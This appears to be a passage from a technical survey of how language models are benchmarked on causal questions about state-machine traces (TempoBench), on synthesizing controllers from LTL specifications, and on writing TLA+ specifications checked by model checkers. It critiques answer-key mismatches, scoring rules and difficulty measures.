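
A program can compute any of these answers without error, so formal verification does not determine which one belongs in the answer key. Whether a causal label is correct depends on the definition of cause, the chosen effect and, if the definition uses contingencies, the variables that they can hold fixed. A benchmark builder has to publish these choices too, and state the same definition and effect in the question.

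## How models do on cause questions, and whether question and answer key match

Language models score much lower on TempoBench's cause questions than on its simulation questions, although both use the same machines and traces. In the cause task, called MIN, the model lists the necessary input literals for each step of the trace, or writes "no constraints" if there are none. A step counts as correct only if the list matches the answer key exactly, so a single extra literal makes it wrong.

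Holzer and colleagues report three scores for this task. MIN covers every step, and MIN+ covers only the steps for which the answer key lists at least one literal. They describe MIN-Hard as a separate set of samples with no empty answers. The six configurations they tested in 2026 scored 21.0% to 32.8% on MIN+, compared with 75.3% to 96.0% on SIM. All six are older than the strongest public models of late 2026.

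| Configuration (2026) | MIN | MIN+ | Overspecified MIN steps | Exact copies of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 24.6% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2% | 32.8% | 60.1% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.3% | 21.0% | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 3.7% | 24.4% | 99.5% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 79.2% | 24.8% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 23.3% |

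The MIN and MIN+ columns are averages over traces, while the last two columns pool all steps, so the columns can't be added across a row. An answer is overspecified if it contains a literal that is not in the key, and underspecified if its only error is leaving out literals from the key. For the four configurations without extended reasoning, more than 94% of the wrong MIN steps are overspecified. Most of these answers repeat the whole guard of the transition that the machine took.

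Holzer and colleagues conclude that the models can simulate a machine but can't attribute its outputs to causes. In their view, SIM mostly requires finding the right line in the list of transitions. A model can copy the guard from that line without considering whether each literal in it mattered, so they treat copied guards as the clearest sign that a model is looking up answers instead of reasoning about causes.

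R1 and V3.2 with reasoning used around 20,000 tokens per sample and copied far less, but on about 38% of the MIN+ steps they left out necessary literals without adding any others. Holzer and colleagues take this to mean that longer reasoning replaces one kind of error with another. They write in the abstract that performance on the cause task falls below 25%, which is true of four of the six configurations on MIN+.

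### What simple strategies score

About four out of five steps in the answer key have the answer "no constraints". One of the small models that Holzer and colleagues trained gave this answer every time and scored 81.8% on MIN. Both reasoning configurations scored below that, so their MIN scores alone are not evidence of causal reasoning. The 79.2% score for V3.2 with reasoning also conflicts with the rule that unparsed replies score zero, because the program could parse only 77.8% of this model's replies. In a separate breakdown that pools all steps, the model scored 55.2%.

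MIN+ leaves out the empty answers, but models can still score on it by copying the guard, which is the right answer whenever every literal in the guard was necessary. Holzer and colleagues overlook this case when they write that a copy always contains an unnecessary literal. Haiku 4.5 and V3.2 without reasoning both copied the guard on about 93% of all steps, and both scored exactly 24.41% on MIN+ when only the first answer in the key counts. Two different models are unlikely to get identical scores unless they were right on the same steps, so a program that only copied guards would probably score about 24%. V3.2 with reasoning scores about the same and V3 scores lower, so only Sonnet 4.6 and R1 are clearly better than copying.

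The 94% figure for overspecification is high partly because many answers in the key are empty. When the correct answer is "no constraints", the only possible mistake in a readable answer is to list too much. On the MIN+ steps, where an answer can also list too little, overspecification makes up 81% or 91% of Sonnet 4.6's errors, depending on which of two published breakdowns is used, and between 27% and 55% for the two reasoning configurations.

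Holzer and colleagues also write that the models find the causal literals but then add others. The error counts don't establish this, because an answer that adds one literal and omits another also counts as overspecified.

### What the prompt asks for

A low score is evidence about causal reasoning only if the question and the answer key concern the same effect. Holzer and colleagues describe the effect differently in different places:

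| Place | What the inputs have to account for |
|---|---|
| Definition of the task | one target output, with inputs from every step up to it |
| Main part of the prompt | each step's output and next state |
| Last line of the prompt | each step's output |
| Training examples | each step's output |
| Algorithm 1, as printed | each step's output |

In the main part of the prompt, the model has to find the literals required "for this transition to occur", meaning that the machine produces the same output and moves to the same next state. The guard is usually the right answer. It is the condition under which the machine takes the transition, so every literal in the guard is needed if no other transition from that state has the same output and next state. Haiku 4.5, which scored 4.0% on MIN, may therefore have answered this question correctly on more than nine steps out of ten.

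The last line of the prompt mentions only the output. In the start state of the seven-state arbiter, four transitions lead to four different states but have the same output. So the inputs try₀ and try₁ are both necessary for the output and next state together, but neither is necessary for the output alone. A model has to choose between these two readings of the question without knowing which one the answer key follows.

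The prompt also contains a logical error. It gives these conditions for a list of literals:

- Sufficiency: at least one complete input that agrees with the list leads to the observed output and next state.
- Necessity: if any literal is removed from the list, no input that agrees with the remaining literals leads to that output and next state.

"At least one" should be "every", and "no input" should be "not every input". Suppose the machine moved from state 5 to state 4 because try₁ was true, and a model answers "try₁". Removing this literal leaves an empty list, which every input agrees with, including the one the machine read. That input still leads to the observed transition, so with the "no input" wording, the answer fails the necessity condition.

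The same argument rules out every non-empty list, because an input that agrees with the whole list also agrees with any part of it. Read literally, then, the conditions make "no constraints" the correct answer at every step of every trace. Most people would guess the prompt's intended meaning, and the many copied guards suggest that the models without extended reasoning did not follow the literal wording. But a model that checks the conditions one by one could give empty answers for this reason.

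### Three questions about one run

The published eight-step run of the seven-state arbiter is small enough that one can work out by hand what the answer key would be for each version of the question. In the table, "none" means "no constraints".

| Step | State | Needed for this step's output | Needed for this step's output and next state | Needed for the output at step 7 | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
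| 0 | 0 | none | not try₀, try₁ | none | none |
| 1 | 2 | none | try₀ | none | none |
| 2 | 6 | none | try₁ | none | none |
| 3 | 4 | none | try₀ | none | none |
| 4 | 6 | none | try₁ | none | none |
| 5 | 4 | none | not try₀ | none | none |
| 6 | 5 | none | try₁ | try₁ | try₁ |
| 7 | 4 | none | not try₀ | none | none |
| Steps that match the label | | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | |

Only the question about the last output reproduces all eight labels, and the prompt does not mention this effect. A model that reasoned perfectly would get one step right if it followed the main part of the prompt and seven if it followed the last line. In the second case it would still score zero on MIN+, because MIN+ counts only step 6.

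The first version of TempoBench may explain how this happened. In its printed example, the prompt names the effect as "XXX g", meaning that g is true at step 3, and the answer key gives one list of inputs per step, all for that single effect. The labels of the eight-step sample have the same form. The answer key may still work this way, while the new prompt treats each step as a separate question.

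One sample isn't enough to establish what the other labels refer to. However, so many labels are empty that the key as a whole is unlikely to follow the main part of the prompt. For the question asked there, a label can be empty only if every input leads to the same output and next state. The seven-state arbiter has no such state, and the machines average more than three transitions per state. The other labels may still concern each step's own output, or follow some other rule that happens to give the same result on this run.

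If the mismatch is common, it would explain much of the overspecification, since a copied guard is usually correct for the main part of the prompt. It could also explain why the reasoning configurations do well on MIN but poorly on MIN+. A model that accounts only for each step's own output will give many empty answers and miss inputs that matter only for a later output.

The mismatch would not explain why models given the same prompt answered so differently. Answers that are wrong for all three questions would still be errors, but the published breakdowns don't count these separately. The mismatch also doesn't affect the SIM scores.

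Holzer and colleagues posted the revision in June 2026. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, had no comments that month, and there seems to be no published reply or correction on this point. Anyone with the machines, traces and stored replies could settle the matter without running any models again, by computing an answer key for each of the three questions and scoring the replies against all three keys. The public datasets on Hugging Face mentioned in the documentation of *Tempo-Bench*, the software package for the first version's tasks, could be a starting point.

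### The same run as a story

Holzer and colleagues also used the eight-step sample to test whether a story makes the task easier. They turned the arbiter into the control system of an overheating reactor on a mining station. Setting try₀ to true became "engaging the Primary Coolant Loop", and setting try₁ to true became "engaging the Secondary Thermal Sink". The prompt presented all 16 transitions as an archive of past observations, followed by a log of eight days. For each day, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide which of the crew's actions were necessary by considering whether the reactor would have responded differently if the crew had done the opposite.

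Sonnet 4.6 got seven of the eight steps right in formal notation, but only three with the story. The seven it got right in formal notation are the ones labelled "no constraints", and it missed the one real cause, at step 6. Answering "no constraints" for every step would have scored the same. "No constraints" is also the correct answer for every step if the question is about that step's own output.

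When given the story, the model listed unnecessary inputs at steps 0 to 4. Holzer and colleagues trace this to their own archive. In the machine, all transitions out of a state have the same output, so the story should describe the same response for each of them. It does this for only two of the seven states. For the others, the response depends on where the transition leads. From the start state, for example, bypassing both systems gives "Sub-system Dormancy", and engaging only the thermal sink gives "Total System Shutdown". The crew engaged only the thermal sink on day 1, and the model answered that both of their choices were necessary. Holzer and colleagues accept that this is correct for the story as written, and attribute all five false positives to the changed question.

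That explanation works for four of them. At step 3, which is day 4 of the story, the machine is in state 4, and the archive describes the same response for both transitions out of this state. The model still listed the coolant loop as necessary. The machine is in state 4 again at steps 5 and 7, where the model correctly answered that the action made no difference. The log may have misled the model, because it describes the core as "crashed" on day 4 and "unstable" on day 6.

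The correct answer at step 6 is weaker evidence than Holzer and colleagues suggest that the archive enabled the model to consider alternatives properly. The model reasoned that without the thermal sink, the reactor would have gone to state 3 instead of state 4. The thermal sink decides between the same two states at steps 2 and 4, and the model listed it there too, but the answer key has "no constraints" for those steps. An answer based only on the next state is therefore right at step 6 by coincidence.

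Holzer and colleagues conclude from the experiment that a question about the causes of an event in an incident report or AI agent log may get an answer that explains a change of state when the question was about an output. Such records usually describe what happened next, not which signal a system emitted at each step. The example illustrates the problem well, but one run with one model is not enough to tell how often it occurs or whether stories are harder than formal notation in general.

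### Hidden transitions

The test machines also appear in the training data, so Holzer and colleagues checked whether models had memorized them. They removed 50% or 75% of the transitions from the prompt and asked the same questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained on TempoBench, the scores were:

| Transitions shown | SIM | MIN | MIN+ | Guard copies on MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59.8% | 36.3% | 15.6% | 48.1% |
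| 50% | 21.7% | 38.3% | 12.6% | 45.2% |
| 25% | 8.8% | 30.3% | 12.2% | 54.5% |

The drop on SIM shows that the model read the machine from the prompt. In a printed example, the model gets all seven steps of a run right when every transition is visible. With half of the transitions hidden, the one needed for the first step is missing. The model correctly rejects the two transitions it can see, but guesses the wrong next state and gets only one of the seven steps right. With three quarters hidden, it accepts a transition that requires try₀ to be false, although try₀ is true.

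The MIN scores changed much less. Holzer and colleagues see the higher rate of copying as a sign that the model uses the list of transitions for lookup. The rate fell slightly before it rose, though, so the trend is weak. A simpler explanation for the small change on MIN is that a model doesn't need the transitions to answer "no constraints", which is correct on most steps.

Hiding transitions affected DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning differently. Its MIN score fell from 71.8% to 46.4%, while its MIN+ score stayed about the same, so the loss must come mainly from steps where the correct answer is "no constraints". To establish that an input made no difference, a model has to check where the other inputs would have led, and the hidden transitions contained that information. A model that only copied guards would have answered few of these steps correctly even before the transitions were hidden.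 The result therefore suggests that DeepSeek compared alternatives, which doesn't fit the view that models answer cause questions by lookup alone.

### MIN-Hard and alternative answers

Holzer and colleagues added MIN-Hard so that models could not gain by answering "no constraints". They report that DeepSeek R1 scored 25.9% on it, about twice the score of their best trained model with 8 billion parameters. Elsewhere they list the same figure, 25.89%, as R1's score on only the constrained steps of 250 hard samples. R1 scored 64% on all steps of those samples. The two scores would be the same if every step were constrained, so "no constraints" must be the correct answer for some steps. R1's MIN-Hard score therefore appears to be a MIN+ score on harder samples.

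This probably also explains why the error breakdown puts R1 at 59.0% under the name MIN-Hard, since that figure seems to include the empty answers. The small trained models score the same on all steps as on constrained steps, as they should on a set without empty answers. The comparison between R1 and the trained model therefore probably uses two different sets of samples.

On the constrained steps of the 250 hard samples, Haiku 4.5 scored 21.3%, and V3.2 scored 19.9% without reasoning and 24.1% with it. These figures are only slightly lower than the models' overall MIN+ scores. R1's score fell more, from 32.1% to 25.9%.

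Another safeguard is relaxed scoring, which accepts any of the minimal sets in the key instead of only the first. It left scores unchanged in 51 of the 76 configurations, and the largest gain, 2.57 points, was for V3.2 with reasoning on MIN+. Holzer and colleagues write that their main results use strict scoring, but the 32.8% for Sonnet 4.6 is its relaxed score, and its strict score is 31.0%.

Alternative answers therefore account for little of the gap between SIM and MIN+. But relaxed scoring can't correct for a mismatch between question and key, because all the sets it accepts concern the key's effect. If the prompt is about a different effect, accepting more sets doesn't help a model that answered the prompt.

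### Results when the prompt names the effect

The first version of TempoBench provides some evidence on cause questions that state the effect clearly. In 2025 Holzer and colleagues tested five models on a normal and a hard set. They scored the listed literals against the answer key with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed literals that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's literals that the model listed).

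| Model (2025) | F1, normal set | F1, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 37.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 5.1% |

Naming the effect did not make the task easy, so an unclear question can't be the only reason that models do badly on causes. But the errors follow a different pattern from those in the revision. On the hard set, the five models together had a precision of 19.9% and a recall of 5.4%, so they listed only about a quarter as many literals as the key, which is the opposite of overspecification. On the normal set, precision was 57.1% and recall was 62.1%, so they listed about 9% more literals than the key.

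A token limit may have contributed to the low recall. The example command for the cause task in the *Tempo-Bench* documentation allows the model only 256 tokens. If the published runs had a similar limit, it would have cut off many long answers, especially since the prompt also asks for a step-by-step explanation. The two versions also use different models and machines, so the wording of the prompt is only one possible reason for the change from omissions to overspecification.

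A fairer version of MIN would name one output and define what counts as a cause. For the eight-step sample, the question could be: "Give a smallest set of input values from steps 0 to 7 that guarantees the observed output at step 7, whatever the other inputs are." The answer is try₁ at step 6. If a model still listed the guard of every transition, the extra literals would be real errors.

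## Asking models to synthesize the machine themselves

A benchmark builder can reverse the task by giving the language model a specification and asking it to write a machine, which a model checker then tests against the specification. Every machine that satisfies the specification counts as correct, so there is no answer key for the question to conflict with, and it no longer matters which of the possible machines a synthesis tool would have chosen. For the two-client arbiter, the language model could write a machine that alternates the grants or one that keeps granting the resource to one client until the other makes a request.

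Checking a machine is also much easier than finding one. Model checking an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, whereas synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. A benchmark can therefore include specifications that no synthesis tool has solved.

### Checking a machine

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, asked for machines in two formats. One is SMV, the input language of the model checker nuXmv. The arbiter that alternates the grants looks like this in SMV:

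```
MODULE main
IVAR
  r1 : boolean;
  r2 : boolean;
VAR
  turn2 : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(turn2) := FALSE;
  next(turn2) := !turn2;
DEFINE
  g1 := !turn2;
  g2 := turn2;
```

The other is AIGER, the circuit format that SYNTCOMP uses. In AIGER, the same arbiter is mostly a list of numbers:

```
aag 3 2 1 2 0
2
4
6 7
7
6
i0 r1
i1 r2
o0 g1
o1 g2
```

The first line gives the highest variable number, followed by the counts of inputs, latches, outputs and AND gates. An even number stands for a variable and the next odd number for its negation, so "6 7" describes a latch that changes value at every step. If a language model writes "6 6" instead, the file is still valid, but the latch never changes and client 1 gets every grant.

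The check starts by parsing the file, which catches errors such as a wrong count in the first line. A converter then translates the specification for nuXmv, which searches for a run of the machine that violates it. For the arbiter with "6 6", nuXmv could return a run in which client 2 makes a request at step 0 and never gets a grant.

Machines written in SMV need two further tests because the language can also describe machines that no one could build. The first test is for deadlocks. An LTL formula concerns infinite traces, so a machine that always gets stuck has no trace that could violate the formula and passes even if the formula is "false". Egolf and colleagues therefore ran nuXmv with an option that requires every state to have a next state.

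The second test is for determinism. An SMV program can leave a variable's value open, which can let it satisfy a formula that no real controller could. For example, G(g₁ ↔ X r₁) is unrealizable because g₁ would have to predict client 1's next request. A program could still guess the request, set g₁ to match, and then accept only an input that agrees with the guess. It never gets stuck, and all its runs satisfy the formula, but a real controller can't refuse an input.

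To detect such programs, Egolf and colleagues run two copies of the machine on the same inputs and use the model checker to check that their states always agree. In the example, the copies can make different guesses, so the test fails. The prompt also forbids the constraints that a program would need to refuse inputs. None of GPT-5's 229 accepted SMV machines used such a trick. The determinism test passed 225 of them, and Egolf and colleagues confirmed by hand that the other four were deterministic after the test timed out.

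AIGER circuits don't need either test, because they always compute exactly one next state. In both formats, every machine still passes if the specification's assumptions contradict each other.

### From trained networks to general-purpose models

The first neural approaches used networks trained only for this task. *Neural Circuit Synthesis from Specification Patterns* (2021) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on circuits that a synthesis tool had produced. A network that repairs faulty circuits followed in 2023, and a solver that combines a neural network with symbolic tools followed in 2024. *Natural Synthesis* describes the earlier networks as comparatively small. Recent studies instead use general-purpose language models without extra training.

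### GPT-5 against ltlsynt

In March 2026 Egolf and colleagues compared two such models with *ltlsynt*, the tool that TempoBench uses to build its machines. They selected the 433 of SYNTCOMP 2025's 1,586 LTL specifications that the organizers had marked as realizable. *ltlsynt* had ten minutes for each specification. It produced 396 machines, ran out of time on 34 specifications and crashed on three.

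GPT-5 had one attempt per specification and format, with medium reasoning effort and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. Its attempts ended as follows:

| Result | AIGER | SMV |
|---|---|---|
| Correct machine | 150 | 229 |
| Syntax error | 145 | 51 |
| Machine violates the specification | 48 | 40 |
| Token budget exhausted, no answer | 90 | 72 |
| Model checker ran out of time | 0 | 41 |

In both formats, logical errors were less common than syntax errors or exhausted budgets. When the model checker reached a verdict on a readable machine, GPT-5 was right 76% of the time in AIGER and 85% in SMV. These figures probably overstate its ability, since it is likely to have run out of tokens on the harder specifications. But they show that a score of 150 out of 433 is a poor measure of how well GPT-5 understands LTL. Asking for SMV instead of AIGER raised the number of correct machines by more than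 half for the same specifications.

The other model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, could retry until its ten minutes were up. Each retry used the same prompt, with no information about what had gone wrong. The model solved 50 specifications in SMV and four in AIGER, and one of the SMV solutions took 135 attempts.

The model checker could verify only 354 of *ltlsynt*'s 396 machines within another ten minutes. Egolf and colleagues count the other 42 as correct in their time statistics because the tool's method guarantees correctness, whereas GPT-5's 41 unchecked machines count as failures. The ranking would be the same even if all 41 were correct, because GPT-5 would then have 270 solutions in SMV, compared with the 354 confirmed for *ltlsynt*. *ltlsynt* was also much faster, averaging 4.6 seconds per solution against 107 for GPT-5 in SMV. GPT-5 solved only five specifications in one of the formats that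 no other method solved.

### Reasoning models with counterexamples

Two months later, Schmitt and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all 1,586 specifications, including those marked as unrealizable or unknown, and set both models to their highest reasoning level. The models wrote their machines in Verilog, a widely used hardware description language.

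The models also had to decide whether each specification was realizable. If it wasn't, they had to write a strategy for the environment that defeats every system, such as always making both requests to an arbiter that must grant each request immediately. A model checker can test this strategy too by confirming that the specification fails whatever the system does.

When a check failed, the model received the counterexample and could try again, up to two times. For the faulty arbiter above, it would see the run in which client 2 never gets a grant. Schmitt and colleagues report these numbers of solved specifications, out of 1,586:

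| Solver (2026) | First attempt | After one counterexample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| *ltlsynt* | 1,297 | – | – |
| SemML, another synthesis tool | 1,295 | – | – |

GPT-5.5 outperformed both tools on its first attempt, while Gemini did so only after receiving a counterexample. A second attempt would probably help even without a counterexample, so not all of the increase is due to the feedback. The model checker also ran out of time on many machines, some of which may have been correct.

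### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of specifications. In March, *ltlsynt* missed only 37 of the 433 realizable specifications, so no competitor could have beaten it by more than 37 on those. GPT-5.5's final lead in May was 170. If *ltlsynt* did as well on the realizable specifications in May as in March, at least 133 of that lead came from specifications marked as unrealizable or unknown. Egolf and colleagues had left those out to avoid confusing the models. So both results can be right, and GPT-5.5's lead does not show that it is better than *ltlsynt* at building controllers for realizable specifications.

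Schmitt and colleagues' comparison lists GPT-5 as solving 229 of 1,586 specifications, or 14%. But GPT-5 attempted only 433 of them, and it solved 53% of those.

They attribute their better results to the unrealizable specifications, the use of Verilog, the counterexamples and the larger reasoning budgets. Reasoning certainly matters, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications with reasoning switched off and 1,287 with medium effort, the setting that GPT-5 had in March. The higher figure is almost as many as *ltlsynt* solved.

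However, a larger budget is unlikely to be the main reason that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 used an average of about 3,450 reasoning tokens per specification, whereas GPT-5's answers in SMV averaged 8,930 tokens in total. The newer model also solved a larger share of specifications, though from a different set. Either the model had improved or Verilog suits language models better, and probably both. To separate these effects, someone would have to run GPT-5.5 on the 433 realizable specifications in SMV, or GPT-5 on the full set in Verilog. Even GPT-5.5 is older than the strongest public models of late 2026.

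### Specifications in plain English

Schmitt and colleagues also wrote plain-English versions of 57 specifications of adjustable size, and set each to the largest size in the competition. The best synthesis tools solved 19 of the formal versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38. The tools can't take the English versions as input. Gemini solved 31 of these when it wrote Verilog directly and 30 when it first wrote a formal specification. The model checker tested every machine against the original formal specification.

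Gemini's own formal specifications were much less reliable than its machines. On average over three runs, about nine of the 57 were provably equivalent to the originals, nine were provably different, and 13 had syntax errors. For the remaining 26, the comparison timed out. About 34 machines satisfied the specification Gemini wrote, but only 26 of these also satisfied the original, so checking against Gemini's version alone would have accepted about eight incorrect machines.

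### When the model writes the specification

In other tests, the language model's only task is to write the specification. These tests usually use TLA+, where a specification describes a machine by its initial states and permitted steps, along with properties the machine should have. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, explores the machine's reachable states and looks for violations of those properties, but it can't check whether the machine or the properties match what the user wanted.

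In *TLA+-Bench*, the model receives a description of a system in English. Its TLA+ code must parse, and TLC must then run it without finding a violation of the properties listed in a prepared configuration file. On 100 specifications, the three strongest models wrote valid code far more often than code that passed both tests:

| Result (2026) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
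| Valid TLA+ | 89% | 87% | 63% |
| Passed TLC | 4% | 16% | 10% |

Many of the failures were due to mismatched names. The configuration file refers to constants and properties by name, and the models had to work out these names from the description. For a specification of a clock, one model called its main formula "Spec" while the file used "HC", so TLC couldn't run it. When the prompt included the names, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 16% to 26%.

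Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the file supplies only the name of each property and the model writes the definition. For example, if the file lists a property called "MutualExclusion" for the arbiter, a model could define it as "g₁ is either true or false", and TLC would find no violation even if both grants were always true.

The three models passed 30 of 300 attempts. In nine of those passes, the machine never left its initial state, and in another nine, the only property checked was that variables have values of the right type. Without these 18 passes, the pass rate falls from 10% to 4%.

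*TLA+-Bench* also reports a stricter figure of 1.7%, but the test behind it is doubtful. The test replaces the invariants in a passing specification with "true", runs TLC again, and counts the original pass as meaningful only if the new run fails. Since nothing can violate "true", the new run should fail only if the specification also uses the invariant for another purpose, such as setting the initial values. A better test would change the machine, for example by allowing both grants at once, and check whether TLC reports a violation of the original invariant.

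### Comparing specifications with a real system

If the system already exists, a benchmark can compare the specification with its actual behavior. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, gave models the source code of real systems and asked for TLA+ specifications of them. Besides checking the syntax and running TLC, they test each specification in two ways:

- **Conformance:** do traces recorded from the real system fit the specification?
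- **Invariants:** does the specification have properties that experts expect of the system, such as mutual exclusion?

The two tests catch opposite errors. A specification of the arbiter that permits any grants at any time fits every trace but violates mutual exclusion. A specification that never permits a grant satisfies mutual exclusion but doesn't fit a trace in which a client receives a grant.

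Both tests rely on a language model to match the names in the specification to those in the logs and the invariants, so neither is purely formal. Cheng and colleagues inspected these matches and found them correct. They also tested ten variants of two specifications known to be correct, and all ten received full scores.

The 2025 results include a specification that has mostly the right properties but describes the wrong system. Etcd is a distributed database that uses the Raft protocol to keep its copies in agreement. The best specification of its Raft code came from an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4 to translate code statement by statement. It satisfied 92% of the invariants, but only 15% of the actions in the code passed the conformance test. The same agent scored 100% on both measures for a spinlock, a simple lock that makes threads wait their turn.

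In a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems research, the SysMoBench team described a typical error. Servers in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs, elect a leader by exchanging votes, and a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's specification instead kept both votes in a set, as many textbook examples do, so it could reach vote counts that are impossible in ZooKeeper. Leading models averaged around 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, though their syntax was nearly perfect. Specula, the team's own agent for writing TLA+, got full marks on both.

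Even when a specification gets full marks, some of its behavior remains unchecked. A review on the blog emptysqua.re points out that recorded traces cover only a tiny part of what a system can do. An error goes undetected if it concerns a situation that never occurs in the traces and violates none of the invariants. The reviewer also found that the prompts list which actions to include and which to leave out, and thinks a person who had worked that out would be most of the way to a finished specification.

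### Replaying a spinlock

A specification can pass every other test and still fail when compared with recorded behavior. Dubray (2026) found this in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, where four Claude models wrote specifications of SysMoBench's spinlock as JavaScript programs. All four had valid syntax, ran without errors and satisfied the three invariants. Dubray then took 28 single steps from recordings of the real spinlock, set each program to the state before the step, and checked whether it reached the right next state.

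| Model (2026) | All 28 steps | The 22 steps that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 0% |

Haiku's program never leaves its initial state. That is enough to satisfy the invariants, and the program scores 21% on the replay because six of the 28 steps change nothing.

Fable 5's program failed every step in which a thread releases the lock, although releasing the lock works when the program runs from its initial state. The program uses an extra variable to record what each thread is doing, and allows a release only if that variable has the right value. The replay sets the lock's visible state but not this variable, so the program blocks the release. Dubray treats this as a defect in the specification, but it could equally be a defect in the test, which starts the program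 in a state it would never reach by itself.

When Dubray instead asked for a simpler kind of program, a function that computes the next visible state from the current one, all 40 programs for the spinlock and a distributed lock service passed every test. None of the 20 programs for Etcd's version of Raft did, although a specification Dubray had written by hand matched all 97 recorded steps. Dubray concludes that the difficulty at this scale is in understanding the protocol, and that a simpler format can't provide that understanding.

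## Setting and measuring difficulty

A program that generates test questions can adjust their difficulty only if its builder knows which settings affect it. The table lists the main settings for questions about runs of a machine. The last column gives their values for the eight-step run of the seven-state arbiter, where the effect is the output at step 7 and the only cause is try₁ at step 6.

| Setting | How a builder can change it | Eight-step run |
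|---|---|---|
| States | through the specification and the synthesis tool | 7 |
| Transitions | through the specification and the synthesis tool | 16 |
| Inputs | in the specification | 2 |
| Trace length | directly | 8 steps |
| Effect depth (number of steps before the effect) | by choosing a different output as the effect | 7 steps |
| Distance from cause to effect | by selecting samples whose causes lie far back | 1 step |

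Effect depth and distance can differ greatly. In this arbiter, the output at step 100 depends on nothing earlier than step 99. In the arbiter with states A and B, the output can depend on much earlier steps. If client 2 makes a request at step 0 and neither client makes another, the grant to client 2 at step 100 depends on that request and on client 1 making none at steps 1 to 99. The causal set then has 100 literals, so a greater distance can also mean a longer answer.

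For questions about formulas, a benchmark builder can also vary the formulas' length and nesting. For example, G(r₁ → F g₁) has three operators, with F nested inside G.

### Hard for an algorithm or for a language model

The amount of computation an answer requires is a poor guide to how hard a language model will find the question. Synthesis for a ten-client arbiter is demanding because there are more than a million combinations of signals. But one machine that satisfies the specification has just ten states and grants the resource to each client in turn, whatever the requests, so a language model can follow it by counting to ten. Conversely, a program can easily run the arbiter with states A and B for 10,000 steps, but the four models tested on StateBench in November 2026 fell to chance level on long sequences of comparable updates.

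Complexity classes can be misleading for a similar reason. They describe how the time or memory an algorithm needs grows across all the formulas of a language, not how hard any one formula is. For example, p → p is obviously valid, even in a logic where validity is undecidable. Bellodi and colleagues compared complexity classes using 500 short formulas, so even a clear difference between the classes would not have shown that complexity caused it.

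### Normal and hard items in the first TempoBench

The first version of TempoBench, from October 2025, divided its 800 samples into normal and hard ones. Holzer and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the arbiter with states A and B receives a request from client 2 at step 0 and no other requests, and the question is what caused the grant to client 2 at step 3. The key has three literals: r₂ at step 0, not r₁ at step 1 and not r₁ at step 2. If a model lists all four input values from steps 0 and 1, two of them are in the key, so its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 57%. Under the revision's exact-match rule, this answer would score zero. A model that lists only r₂ at step 0 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%. Its F1 is 50%, below the mean of 67%, because F1 stays closer to the lower of the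 two figures.

The overall scores moved in opposite directions on the two tasks:

| Task (five models, October 2025) | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Cause questions | 65.6% | 7.5% |
| Trace checking | 52.8% | 61.0% |

The 65.6% average is difficult to reconcile with the individual models' scores, because the best of the five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 61.1% on the normal cause questions. The five models' unweighted average is 46.8% on normal items and 8.1% on hard ones, which is still a steep fall.

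On trace checking, the items labelled hard, which use larger machines, turned out to be easier. One of several possible reasons is that an eight-step trace uses at most eight transitions, however many the machine has, so a larger machine doesn't require more steps of reasoning.

More transitions can also mean simpler guards. In state A, the guard "not r₂" covers two inputs, one with a request from client 1 and one without. If the description gives each input its own line, the model has more transitions to read, but it can look for a line that matches the input exactly instead of evaluating a compound guard such as "r₁ and not r₂, or r₃". However, a longer list takes more searching, which caused many errors in the experiments by Samiei and colleagues.

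A model can also use outputs to tell which state the machine is in, even after making a mistake, if each state has its own output and the trace shows it. It can't do this with a smaller machine whose states share the same outputs.

### Estimating the influence of each feature

The normal and hard sets can differ in several features at once, so comparing them does not reveal which feature matters. Holzer and colleagues therefore fitted regressions that predict the score on a sample from its features. In the first version they used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with five features. Its fit, R², was about 0.65. This measure is defined as

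R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the actual score on a sample, ŷ the predicted score and ȳ the average score. The features therefore accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores.

To divide a prediction among the features, they used SHAP values, which are based on a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose that the average predicted score is 50%, and that the prediction for a sample with 10 steps and 30 states is 30%. If the regression knew only the number of steps, it would predict 40%, and if it knew only the number of states, 45%. The 20-point difference can then be split in two ways:

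| Order in which the regression learns the features | Effect of steps | Effect of states |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, then states | −10 | −10 |
| States, then steps | −15 | −5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −12.5 | −7.5 |

With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. The SHAP values always add up to the difference between the prediction for the sample and the average prediction.

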